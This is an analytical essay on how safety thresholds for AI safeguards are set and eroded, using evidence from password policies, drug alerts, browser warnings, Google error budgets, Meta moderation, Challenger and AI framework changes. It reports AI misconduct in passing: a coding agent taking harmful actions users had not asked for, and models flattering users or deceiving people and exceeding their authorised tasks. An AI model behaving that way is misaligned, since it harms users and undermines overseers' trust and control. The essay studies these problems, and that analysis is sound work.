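If everyone followed the advice, it would cost about 100 times as much as the harm it was meant to prevent. The ratio is still over 70 if users' time is valued at the minimum wage. Even if the advice stopped all phishing, following it would have to take less than 0.6 seconds a day to be worthwhile, or about 2.6 seconds if phishing losses were ten times Herley's estimate.

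However, the $60 million is what phishers stole while some people were already being careful. If those people stopped checking, losses would rise, so the table is a better argument against asking for more effort than against the care people already take. Herley also acknowledges that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeed, and says he isn't encouraging people to ignore security policies.

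Herley complains that security experts treat other people's time as free. In *A Fresh Perspective on Internet Security*, he told Gantenbein about a 2007 talk where an audience of experts laughed at every slide showing users' bad password habits. Their laughter made him suspect that the experts were the ones out of touch.

Only part of Herley's argument carries over to AI. American banks usually repay stolen money, so a bank customer has little personal reason to spend time on precautions. An AI user has even less reason, because a harmful request that gets past the safeguards usually hurts somebody else. But Herley's totals also show that the advice leaves society as a whole worse off, and that result depends on phishing doing fairly modest damage.

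At the value he puts on users' time, a safeguard that took one second of each user's day would cost about $265 million a year. That is too much to pay to prevent $156 million of harm from phishing, but well worth paying to reduce the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point.

### Hospital workarounds and drug alerts

People have much stronger reasons to get around security when somebody's health depends on their work. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security experts and IT staff. They found shared passwords taped to medical devices, and emergency supply rooms with the lock code written on the door. One hospital used sensors to log people out when they walked away from a computer, so staff put polystyrene cups over the sensors. At another,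 the most junior member of each medical team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

These people were losing working time to security measures. One doctor's dictation system timed out after five minutes, and logging in again took a minute. The doctor estimated that this took up almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

The workarounds also put patients at risk. Doctors ordered drugs for the wrong patient because somebody had left another patient's record open, and a technician used a doctor's PIN to create fake reports. Koppel and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, so we can't tell from their examples whether the rules prevented more harm than the workarounds caused. But they report that workarounds were normal, that most hospitals didn't notice them, and that staff often taught them to newcomers as correct practice. A manager who received no complaints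 could easily have believed the sensors were working.

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, but doctors can override the warning. At one large teaching hospital, they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020.

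The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, warns that fatigue from one type of alert can also make doctors less responsive to others. It cites a study of two academic medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013.

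But doctors who override most alerts may still be reading them and correctly deciding that most don't matter. *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* reports that doctors override alerts mainly because they consider them irrelevant. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists checked some of the overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2% of those. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reasons for an override were that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27.1%). In those cases the alert may have been useful even though it was counted as ignored.

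If the 3.2% rate held for all of the teaching hospital's roughly 34,000 overrides, about 1,100 of them still needed a second look. Almost half of the hospital's alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner, so a more precise rule for it might remove thousands of interruptions and make the important alerts easier to notice.

### Browser warnings that people heed

The largest of these studies gives a more hopeful picture. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers to see what people did after more than 25 million security warnings. All the warnings in the study let the user continue to the website anyway. The table shows how often people did so:

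| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a phishing site | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded more than three-quarters of the warnings about malware and phishing. Earlier laboratory studies had made users look much more careless. In two of them, between 55% and 80% of participants ignored Firefox's identity warning on a bank's website. But in one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they either felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

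People mostly heeded the warnings that deserved attention. Both browsers based their warnings about harmful and phishing sites on the same list, which was almost always right. Warnings about a site's identity were mostly false alarms, often because the owner had set up the site badly, and Herley couldn't find any case of one saving a user from harm. This fits his view that users have a reasonable sense of which warnings matter.

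But accuracy can't explain why Chrome users ignored identity warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Firefox required three clicks to continue and Chrome only one, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this mattered much, because 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome also didn't let people past the warning on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure excluded those sites. That could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

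Firefox, unlike Chrome, could also remember a user's decision. Imagine someone who heeds the warning on one website but ignores it on a second website, which they visit nine times. Firefox warns this person twice and records that they ignored half the warnings. Chrome warns them ten times and records that they ignored 90%, although they made the same choices. Chrome's extra warnings may also have taught people to pay less attention to warnings.

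The study covers only people who agreed to share data, and its Firefox identity figure comes from about 11,000 warnings shown to people testing an early version. Its data also don't show which identity warnings were false alarms. Even so, the study shows that people will accept an interruption that is rare and usually justified.

Some protections don't interrupt the user. When an otherwise normal page tried to load something from a dangerous address, Firefox silently blocked that part and showed the rest, while Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Firefox's approach is likely to stay in use longer, because it uses none of the user's compliance budget and gives them no reason to switch it off. The hospital sensors were also automatic, but they kept interrupting people's work, and staff soon covered them with cups.

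Edwards, Poole and Stoll (2007) point out in *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* that automation also takes security decisions away from users and gives them to the system, or to a distant organisation that sets the policy. Few people would object to losing the choice of whether to load a malicious advertisement, but a virologist may object strongly to having no say in whether a question about viruses is too dangerous to answer.

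### Permission prompts for coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run programs for the user, are a new test of this research. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

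As with the drug alerts, a high approval rate could mean that users had stopped reading or that nearly all the commands were harmless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

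Fatigue seems to explain only part of why testers approved dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline looks like alert fatigue, but testers were already approving more than 80% before much fatigue could have built up. Perhaps they had learned to approve prompts automatically in their normal jobs.

The testers also had little to lose, since they weren't working on their own projects. The browser research suggests that people are more careful when they have something at stake. In one laboratory study described by Akhawe and Felt, 53% of all participants ignored an identity warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own login details did. Developers protecting their own code would therefore probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would need to do far better to match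 the classifier.

About 62% of users had already avoided the prompts at some point, either by turning the checks off or by telling Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, so they were willing to review some things. Users could see from a plan what they were about to get, while a prompt often showed one routine command out of dozens.

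In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses the classifier, the default for individual and team plans. The classifier lets most actions go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, Claude usually tries a safer way to do the task. In tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of the real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but there were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

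Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Claude did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic gains commercially from fewer interruptions, since it reports that business customers in auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

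For everyday work, the evidence favours replacing the prompts. The old system relied on attention that users weren't giving, and the new one interrupts them far less and probably catches more. It is also easy for users to accept because it mainly protects them from Claude's mistakes. The classifiers for biology and cybersecurity protect other people from the user, so if users could switch them off, those with harmful plans would be the first to do so.

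### Users who leave

The classifiers run on the developer's servers, so users can't switch them off. This makes the comparison with passwords and warnings less apt. A doctor can override an alert and carry on with the same software, but a biologist can't overrule a block. The biologist can rephrase the question, accept a weaker model's answer, apply for trusted access or use another company's model. Frequent blocks make this last option, called substitution, more likely.

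There is some evidence that users switch models when safeguards get in their way. In September 2026 Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. He gave no figures, and his company benefits when customers want more than one supplier. Other evidence comes from individual cases, such as Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the attack on its systems. These cases show that some users will switch, but not how many do or whether they stay away.

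Counting the people who move to open-weight models wouldn't show whether safeguards drove them away, because people also choose those models for price and privacy. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reduced its cybersecurity interventions and also made it 75% cheaper to reuse material that Claude had already processed. If customers came back that month, either change could have been the reason.

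A clearer test would compare customers who did similar work and paid similar prices but had different numbers of requests blocked. A developer could do this by applying a new classifier to a random half of its customers a few weeks before the rest, then comparing how much each group used the model.

Even a reliable count of users who leave wouldn't show that the blocks were wrong, because some of those users are attackers, and a safeguard that makes attackers switch to a weaker model does some good. Suppose a classifier blocks 99 harmful requests that would otherwise have succeeded. If 60% of the people behind them try another model, and it helps half of them, about 30 still succeed and the classifier has prevented about 69. If they all switch to a model that is just as helpful, the classifier has prevented none.

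It would therefore help to measure how well the models people switch to can do the blocked task. When a user moves to an open-weight model on their own computer, the original developer also can no longer monitor their requests for misuse.

To judge whether a block was a mistake, the developer has to look at the request itself. It could take a random sample of blocked requests from customers who later left, and ask outside specialists how many were harmless and what the customers had lost because of the blocks. If most of the requests came from people doing ordinary laboratory work, the departures would be a good reason to improve the classifier. If many asked for help with attacks, the developer should be glad to have lost the customers who sent them.

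## How organisations set safety thresholds, and whether the thresholds hold

A company that fears losing customers has a reason to loosen its safeguards, whether or not the customers' complaints are fair, while an organisation whose users can't leave has little reason to do so. *Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) found this pattern in the password rules of 75 websites.

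### Password rules and the freedom to leave

Florêncio and Herley rated each site by the weakest password it would accept. If a password has N characters and each can take C values, its strength is N × log₂ C bits, and every extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. Six digits give 19.9 bits, or a million possibilities. Eight characters that mix capitals, small letters and digits give 47.6 bits, or about 200 trillion.

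| Sites | Median strength required (bits) |
|---|---|
| Those with the most traffic | 19.9 |
| Banks and brokerages | 31.0 |
| Large universities | 44.5 |
| Government | 47.6 |
| All sites where users could go elsewhere | 19.9 |
| All sites where they couldn't | 41.5 |

The value at risk doesn't explain these differences in password rules. Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion for clients, accepted six digits. The US weather service required at least 12 characters of three kinds. PayPal, the site that phishers imitated most often, accepted eight digits.

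Florêncio and Herley's explanation is that Amazon may lose a sale whenever a customer forgets a password, while a university loses almost nothing when a student does. Security staff at both want stricter rules, but they meet resistance only at Amazon. The University of Phoenix, which competes for students and advertises heavily, had a weaker rule than most of the other universities.

Government sites and universities may instead have been following official guidelines. A later and much larger survey, *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, found that 12% of websites accepted single-character passwords, often because they used a software default rather than a threshold someone had chosen.

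The lenient rules were safer than they looked, because a site can lock an account after a few wrong guesses. With three guesses a day, an attacker would have only an 11% chance of finding a random six-digit code in 100 years. Longer passwords help mainly when someone steals the site's password file, so a strict rule makes users do extra work in case the site fails to protect that file. But competition doesn't guarantee good rules. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (2022) found that very few popular sites did what researchers recommend, such as rejecting passwords that are known to be common.

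For AI, this suggests that a developer competing for customers would probably set its safety threshold too loose, and a public agency with no competitors would probably set it too strict, unless the people harmed by the resulting mistakes have a say.

Organisations can't easily learn from experience that a threshold is too strict. Florêncio and Herley point out that a site's operators find the limit only by being too lax and suffering break-ins. If no attacks succeed, the rule could be just right or far stricter than necessary. Fable 5's wide safety margin has the same problem.

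An organisation can draw the wrong lesson even from a break-in. After attackers stole 32 million passwords from RockYou, a maker of social media apps, the company required its users to choose longer ones. But it had stored the passwords in plain text, so the longest was as exposed as the shortest.

### A limit on false alarms

Some organisations avoid this bias towards strictness by deciding in advance how many mistakes a safeguard may make. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, an article by the company's engineers, explains how Google does this with static analysis, in which a program checks code for likely bugs without running it.

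Google counts an "effective false positive" whenever a programmer sees a warning and does nothing useful about it. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands, but not wrong ones that lead somebody to tidy up the code. Checks that stop a program from being built must have no effective false positives, while checks that only add a comment during code review may have up to 10%.

Each comment from a check has a "Not useful" button, and reviewers can also click "Please fix". If "Not useful" clicks pass about 10%, the team that runs the system switches the check off until its author improves it. That team therefore holds the veto, rather than the check's author or the programmers whose clicks trigger it. In early 2018, "Please fix" got more than 5,000 clicks a day and "Not useful" got 250.

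The clicks also led to better checks. About once a week, somebody complained about a warning that was correct. The team reworded the warning, and the complaints stopped.

Google's 10% limit on false positives would be a mistake for a classifier that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model. More than 99.9% of blocks by the hypothetical chatbot classifier in the first section are false positives, so the classifier would be switched off under Google's rule. The limit works for Google because bugs are common, tests may catch the ones that get through, and a live service is usually easy to repair. Programmers also want their bugs found, whereas an attacker would click "Not useful" on every block.

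The division of roles does carry over. An AI developer could let a team that didn't build the classifier suspend any new rule that wrongly blocks more requests from, say, toxicologists than an agreed limit allows. The limit would have to be far looser for biological weapons than for spam, and outside specialists, rather than the people who sent the requests, would have to judge whether the blocks were mistakes.

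### A budget for failure

Google weighs reliability against other engineering work even more formally. Its *Embracing Risk* starts from the idea that a service can be too reliable, since every improvement takes engineers away from new features and users eventually stop noticing the difference. In 2006, Google gave YouTube a lower reliability target than its business products because YouTube was still changing quickly.

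A service with an uptime target of 99.9% may fail 0.1% of the time. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, that allows about 43 minutes of failure, which is the service's error budget. Programmers may release new features while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, releases stop until the service is back within its target.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule. It measures budget use over the past four weeks and exempts security fixes and top-priority repairs from the freeze. It also requires an investigation of any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget.

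The product manager usually sets the target, an automatic monitoring system measures failures, and the reliability engineers stop releases. In Thurgood's example, the chief technology officer settles disputes. Google acknowledges that the method works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

Google Cloud (2018) warns that if programmers keep writing features during a long freeze, the changes pile up and a run of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends.

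Organisations can also loosen a target under pressure. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (an SLO, or service level objective, is the reliability target) advises teams to loosen a target they have missed if their customers are still satisfied. If the people involved don't agree that a freeze is appropriate when the budget runs out, they are supposed to renegotiate the policy. This is sensible when the only people affected are the customers whose satisfaction Google measures, but it would be dangerous for a threshold that protects other people, because customer satisfaction doesn't show whether they are safe.

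An error budget also needs failures that are frequent and visible. Google knows within minutes that a service is down, but an AI developer may never learn that its classifier missed a harmful request, and nobody would accept a budget that allowed a certain number of epidemics each quarter. The method suits wrongful blocks much better. Suppose the invented chatbot had a monthly budget for wrongly blocking 0.1% of harmless requests. Its current classifier blocks 0.5% of them, so it would use up the budget in six days, and the developer would then have to improve the classifier before adding any new restrictions.

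### Meta loosens its filters

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to remove fewer posts wrongly and accept that it would miss more posts that broke its rules. It would focus its automatic filters on illegal and very harmful posts, and require much higher confidence before they removed anything. For lesser violations, it would mostly wait for a user to complain. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff", in a passage quoted in Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid*.

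Meta then published figures on both kinds of error, which companies rarely do. The table tracks violent and graphic content, Meta's most closely watched category. Prevalence is the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking posts.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's main explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
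| Early 2025 | US total halved | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | US total down over 75% | Higher again | The effort to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | Under 10% of removals | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| End of 2025 | Similar, apart from a brief fault | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| Spring 2026 | About 9% of removals | 0.20–0.21% | World events |

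The fall in mistakes overstates how much Meta's judgement has improved. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) counts wrongful removals, and a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement doesn't improve. Suppose Meta used to remove 200 posts, 30 of them wrongly, and now removes 100, 9 of them wrongly. Its mistakes would fall by 70%, but more than half of that fall would come from removing fewer posts.

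Prevalence roughly tripled, but the new threshold can't account for all of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that spring's rise to the effort to reduce mistakes. But the biggest measured rise came by the summer, when, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also changed how it trained the people who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) reported a similar effect before the threshold moved. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to world events. Most other categories stayed roughly level.

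Meta's own labellers produce both sets of figures. In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, provided an outside check. It compared Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before the change with those in the six months after. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600.

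But the total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had started recommending more political posts. As a share of all comments, threats rose by about two-thirds and bullying didn't rise at all, though a politician who receives four times as many threats is worse off whatever the share. The AI models that sorted the comments were only about 79% accurate. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed that hate speech had stayed stable.

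Critics can use these figures to debate whether Meta chose the right trade-off, though the figures aren't enough to settle the question. They can't do the same for Fable 5's biology classifier, because Anthropic published how much blocks fell but not how misses changed.

### How exceptions become normal

Meta announced that it was moving its threshold. An organisation can also keep its threshold on paper while gradually accepting more exceptions to it. The classic study of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) by the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

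The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. NASA had known the rings could be damaged since 1981, when gas eroded one on the shuttle's second flight. The design didn't allow for this, but engineers ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. Each safe return after further damage seemed to confirm that judgement.

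The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12°C, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had launched. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers and approved the launch. Some of the engineers later testified that they felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that a launch was safe.

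Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and didn't knowingly gamble with lives. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. Only someone who compared the final decision with the original design would have seen how far the standard had moved.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan's account puts too much weight on culture and too little on power. NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, Thiokol wanted to keep its customer, and managers overruled the people who knew most about the joint. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. Six months before the disaster, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that the problem could lead to deaths. Yet Thiokol continued to approve flights after the memo, which fits Vaughan's account.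 Both explanations are probably partly right, because years of accepted damage made the engineers' case harder to prove, and the managers had the power to reject it.

Another difficulty is that people tend to label small departures from a design as deviance only after a disaster, although engineers accept such departures all the time, usually without harm. The idea of deviance is most useful to an organisation that writes down beforehand how much damage, or how many failed tests, would make it stop.

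### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same choice in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. According to the company's account, published a week after the launch, the update did well in automatic tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the good results.

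OpenAI released the update on 25 April. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call". One likely cause was that the new training gave more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and people often approve of responses that agree with them.

As at NASA, the people with doubts had to prove their case, and the side that wanted to launch had better data. User ratings were also a poor test, because users enjoyed the fault. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the user data looked good.

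In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, after internal tests, Reuters reported. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. In a November statement on managing frontier risks, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

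This is good evidence that an internal threshold can stop a launch at a company under heavy commercial pressure, but weaker evidence about harder cases. The doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra came with test results, unlike the doubts about GPT-4o. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers lost only an upgrade. And a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. It would be much harder for the company to withhold a model that worked perfectly for customers but helped a few of them attack strangers.

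OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. To judge whether the threshold held, outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, the pass mark, and the date the company set it.

### Changes to the frameworks

Developers can also rewrite the thresholds in their safety frameworks. These are some of the main documented changes:

| Date | Developer | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
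| October 2024 | Anthropic | Tests every six months instead of three | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Mass manipulation no longer a critical risk; requirements may be relaxed if a rival releases a risky model | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before establishing that it needed them | Stricter, in practice |
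| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Harmful manipulation added as a critical risk | Stricter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Unconditional promise to pause dropped | Looser |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrower threshold for automated research | Looser |

The list is too short and selective for a count to mean much, but the timing of the changes is informative. Anthropic narrowed its security standard about a week before it first applied that standard to a model. The change may have been reasonable, since stopping a skilled insider is very hard. But when a company changes a requirement just before having to meet it, its compliance doesn't prove that the requirement constrained it. OpenAI and Google also changed their policies on manipulation in opposite directions within five months, so at least one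 of them was responding to something other than the evidence they shared.

If a company would never have kept its promise to pause, dropping the promise gives the public a more accurate picture of what the company would do. But critics can then no longer cite the promise to shame the company into keeping it.

When a company rewrites its framework, the public can at least compare the two versions, but it cannot see a lenient judgement made under an unchanged framework. The public record is also skewed. Outsiders heard about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o because the launch went wrong, and about GPT-6.1 Astra because a newspaper reported the delay. If testers objected to ten other models and the company released them anyway with no visible consequences, those cases would be missing from the record, even though they are the kind of accepted exception that Vaughan found at NASA.

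A developer could fill much of this gap without revealing anything useful to attackers. For each release, it could publish how many of its testers advised against the launch, who overruled them, and whether anyone changed the pass mark after seeing the results.

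## Rules for choosing a threshold when harm and cost are both uncertain

If a company publishes its threshold, outsiders can tell whether the threshold has changed, but not whether it was well chosen. One way to choose a threshold is to estimate the loss from each kind of mistake and pick the setting with the lowest expected total loss. Other rules don't require an estimate for one or both kinds of mistake. The losses and probabilities in the worked examples below are invented.

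### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a request has a probability p of being harmful. Answering it has an expected cost of p × C<sub>miss</sub>, where C<sub>miss</sub> is the average damage from answering a harmful request. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>, where C<sub>false</sub> is what an honest user loses. Blocking is cheaper when p × C<sub>miss</sub> is larger than (1 − p) × C<sub>false</sub>, which rearranges to:

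p > C<sub>false</sub> / (C<sub>false</sub> + C<sub>miss</sub>)

Elkan (2001) derived this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and pointed out that it can justify acting on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

If a false positive costs $1 and a miss costs $1,000, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. If a miss costs $10 million, the threshold is about 1 in 10 million. The table applies the rule to the chatbot from the first section, which gets 100 harmful requests among 100 million a month:

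| Cost of a miss | Block if the chance of harm is above | Harmful requests caught (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 5,700 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 97.6 | 175,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 99.8 | 2.4 million |

The cost of a false positive is fairly easy to estimate, because a developer can ask blocked users what they lost. The cost of a miss is the chance that a harmful request leads to an attack multiplied by the damage the attack would do, and both are guesses. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 and the damage at $100 million gets a cost of $1,000 per miss, while someone who puts them at 1 in 1,000 and $10 billion gets $10 million. There are too few known attacks to show who is right, so disputes about the threshold are mostly about the cost of a miss.

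Elkan showed that the right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful block. A committee that doesn't want to put a dollar value on lives could instead decide how many wrongful blocks it would accept to prevent one miss.

Both costs have to be measured from the same starting point. Elkan found that a widely used dataset on German bank loans broke this rule, so its costs contradicted each other. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it credited every correct block with $10 million of averted damage and also charged every miss $10 million. It would count the same damage twice and halve its threshold.

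Google researchers used a version of the rule in work that informed the safeguards on Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a detector for cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. The weights were 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They chose these weights because attacks are rare and they wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but could accept flagging an occasional look-alike.

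These weights count the share of legitimate requests blocked ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed, so no one can judge them without knowing how common attacks are. If one request in a million is an attack, one miss counts as much as about 100,000 wrongful blocks. If one in 1,000 is an attack, it counts as much as about 100.

The weights also favour ordinary users over security professionals. The detector that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of short look-alike questions and 11.5% of longer look-alike conversations. According to their list of datasets, the data used to set the threshold contained no look-alikes.

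The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Elkan noted that some classifiers rank cases well but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, and recommended finding a working threshold by experiment. This is feasible for a threshold of 1 in 1,000. But to check a threshold of 1 in 10 million, a developer would have to examine tens of millions of requests near it to find a few harmful ones. A regulator couldn't prescribe one score for everybody either, because *RISA* (2026), which tested a method for correcting refusals, found that a single hand-picked threshold doesn't suit every model.

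### When harmful users can go elsewhere

Suppose a stricter threshold would avert $10 million of harm a year if nobody switched to another model, and would cost harmless users $4 million. If a share s of the harmful users get the same help elsewhere, the threshold averts only (1 − s) × $10 million. Once s reaches 60%, the threshold has no net benefit, because the harm it averts is no greater than the $4 million cost.

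This treats all harmful users as equally dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and that highly motivated attackers are the main concern because many other users lack the skill or incentive. If the most capable fifth of harmful users would have done 80% of the damage and all of them switch, the stricter threshold averts only $2 million in damage, even though most harmful users stay.

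If the other model helps attackers succeed only half as often, the stricter threshold still averts $5 million even when everyone switches, so it is worth having. But it may no longer be worthwhile a few months after launch, as open-weight models catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models, with the gap shrinking.

Harmless users can go elsewhere, just as attackers can. If 60% of them get equally good help there at no extra cost, the loss to users falls from $4 million to $1.6 million, and the threshold is again worth having. A developer that counts only the attackers' alternatives will loosen its safeguards too readily.

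Companies may also be wrong about what their rivals' models can do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that a company can't easily measure a competitor's capabilities or see all its safeguards. They add that some risks, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using a weakly protected model. Substitution is a poor excuse for loosening safeguards against such accidents, because the people harmed weren't trying to get around them.

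The answer can also depend on whether one company tightens or all of them do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Suppose 70% of harmful users would switch to another model if one company tightened alone, but only 20% would switch if a regulator made every company tighten, because the rest couldn't use an open-weight model. The same change would avert $3 million in harm in the first case and $8 million in the second, so it would fail the test as a company decision but pass as a regulation.

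### Capping one kind of error

The Neyman-Pearson rule sets a limit on how often the more serious error can occur, then makes the other error as rare as possible within that limit. For a safeguard, this usually means capping misses and then minimising false positives. The rule does not require anyone to decide exactly how much worse one error is than the other. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) presents it as an alternative for cases where it is "difficult or immoral" to assign costs, such as diagnosing a severe disease.

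Someone still has to choose the cap. The chatbot would block 56,000 harmless requests a month with a 5% cap on misses, 500,000 with a 1% cap, and 3.5 million with a 0.1% cap. Statisticians usually cap the more serious error at 5%, which *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as a longstanding convention. That convention doesn't justify letting the chatbot answer up to one in 20 requests for help with a biological weapon.

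A cap also implies how many blocked harmless requests are as bad as one missed harmful request, even if nobody calculates the number. At the 1% setting, catching one more harmful request would mean blocking about 540,000 more harmless ones. By stopping there, the developer in effect treats one miss as about as bad as those 540,000 blocks. It could publish this figure with the cap, so that people who don't want to choose a figure can at least see the one they have accepted.

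Checking that a classifier meets the cap takes more than one good test result. Feng and colleagues warn that if a developer adjusts the threshold until the test shows exactly the permitted error rate, the true rate may well be higher. To be 95% sure that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of harmful examples, a developer must test it on at least 299 fresh ones, and it must catch them all. The examples must also resemble real attacks. The detector that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks but 42.5% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as stories.

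Developers often do the opposite and cap false positives, as Cunningham and colleagues did at 0.1%. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which tests ways to make models refuse only certain topics, counts a method as unfit for deployment if it refuses more than 10% of harmless prompts. For the chatbot, a 10% cap would allow 10 million wrongful blocks a month.

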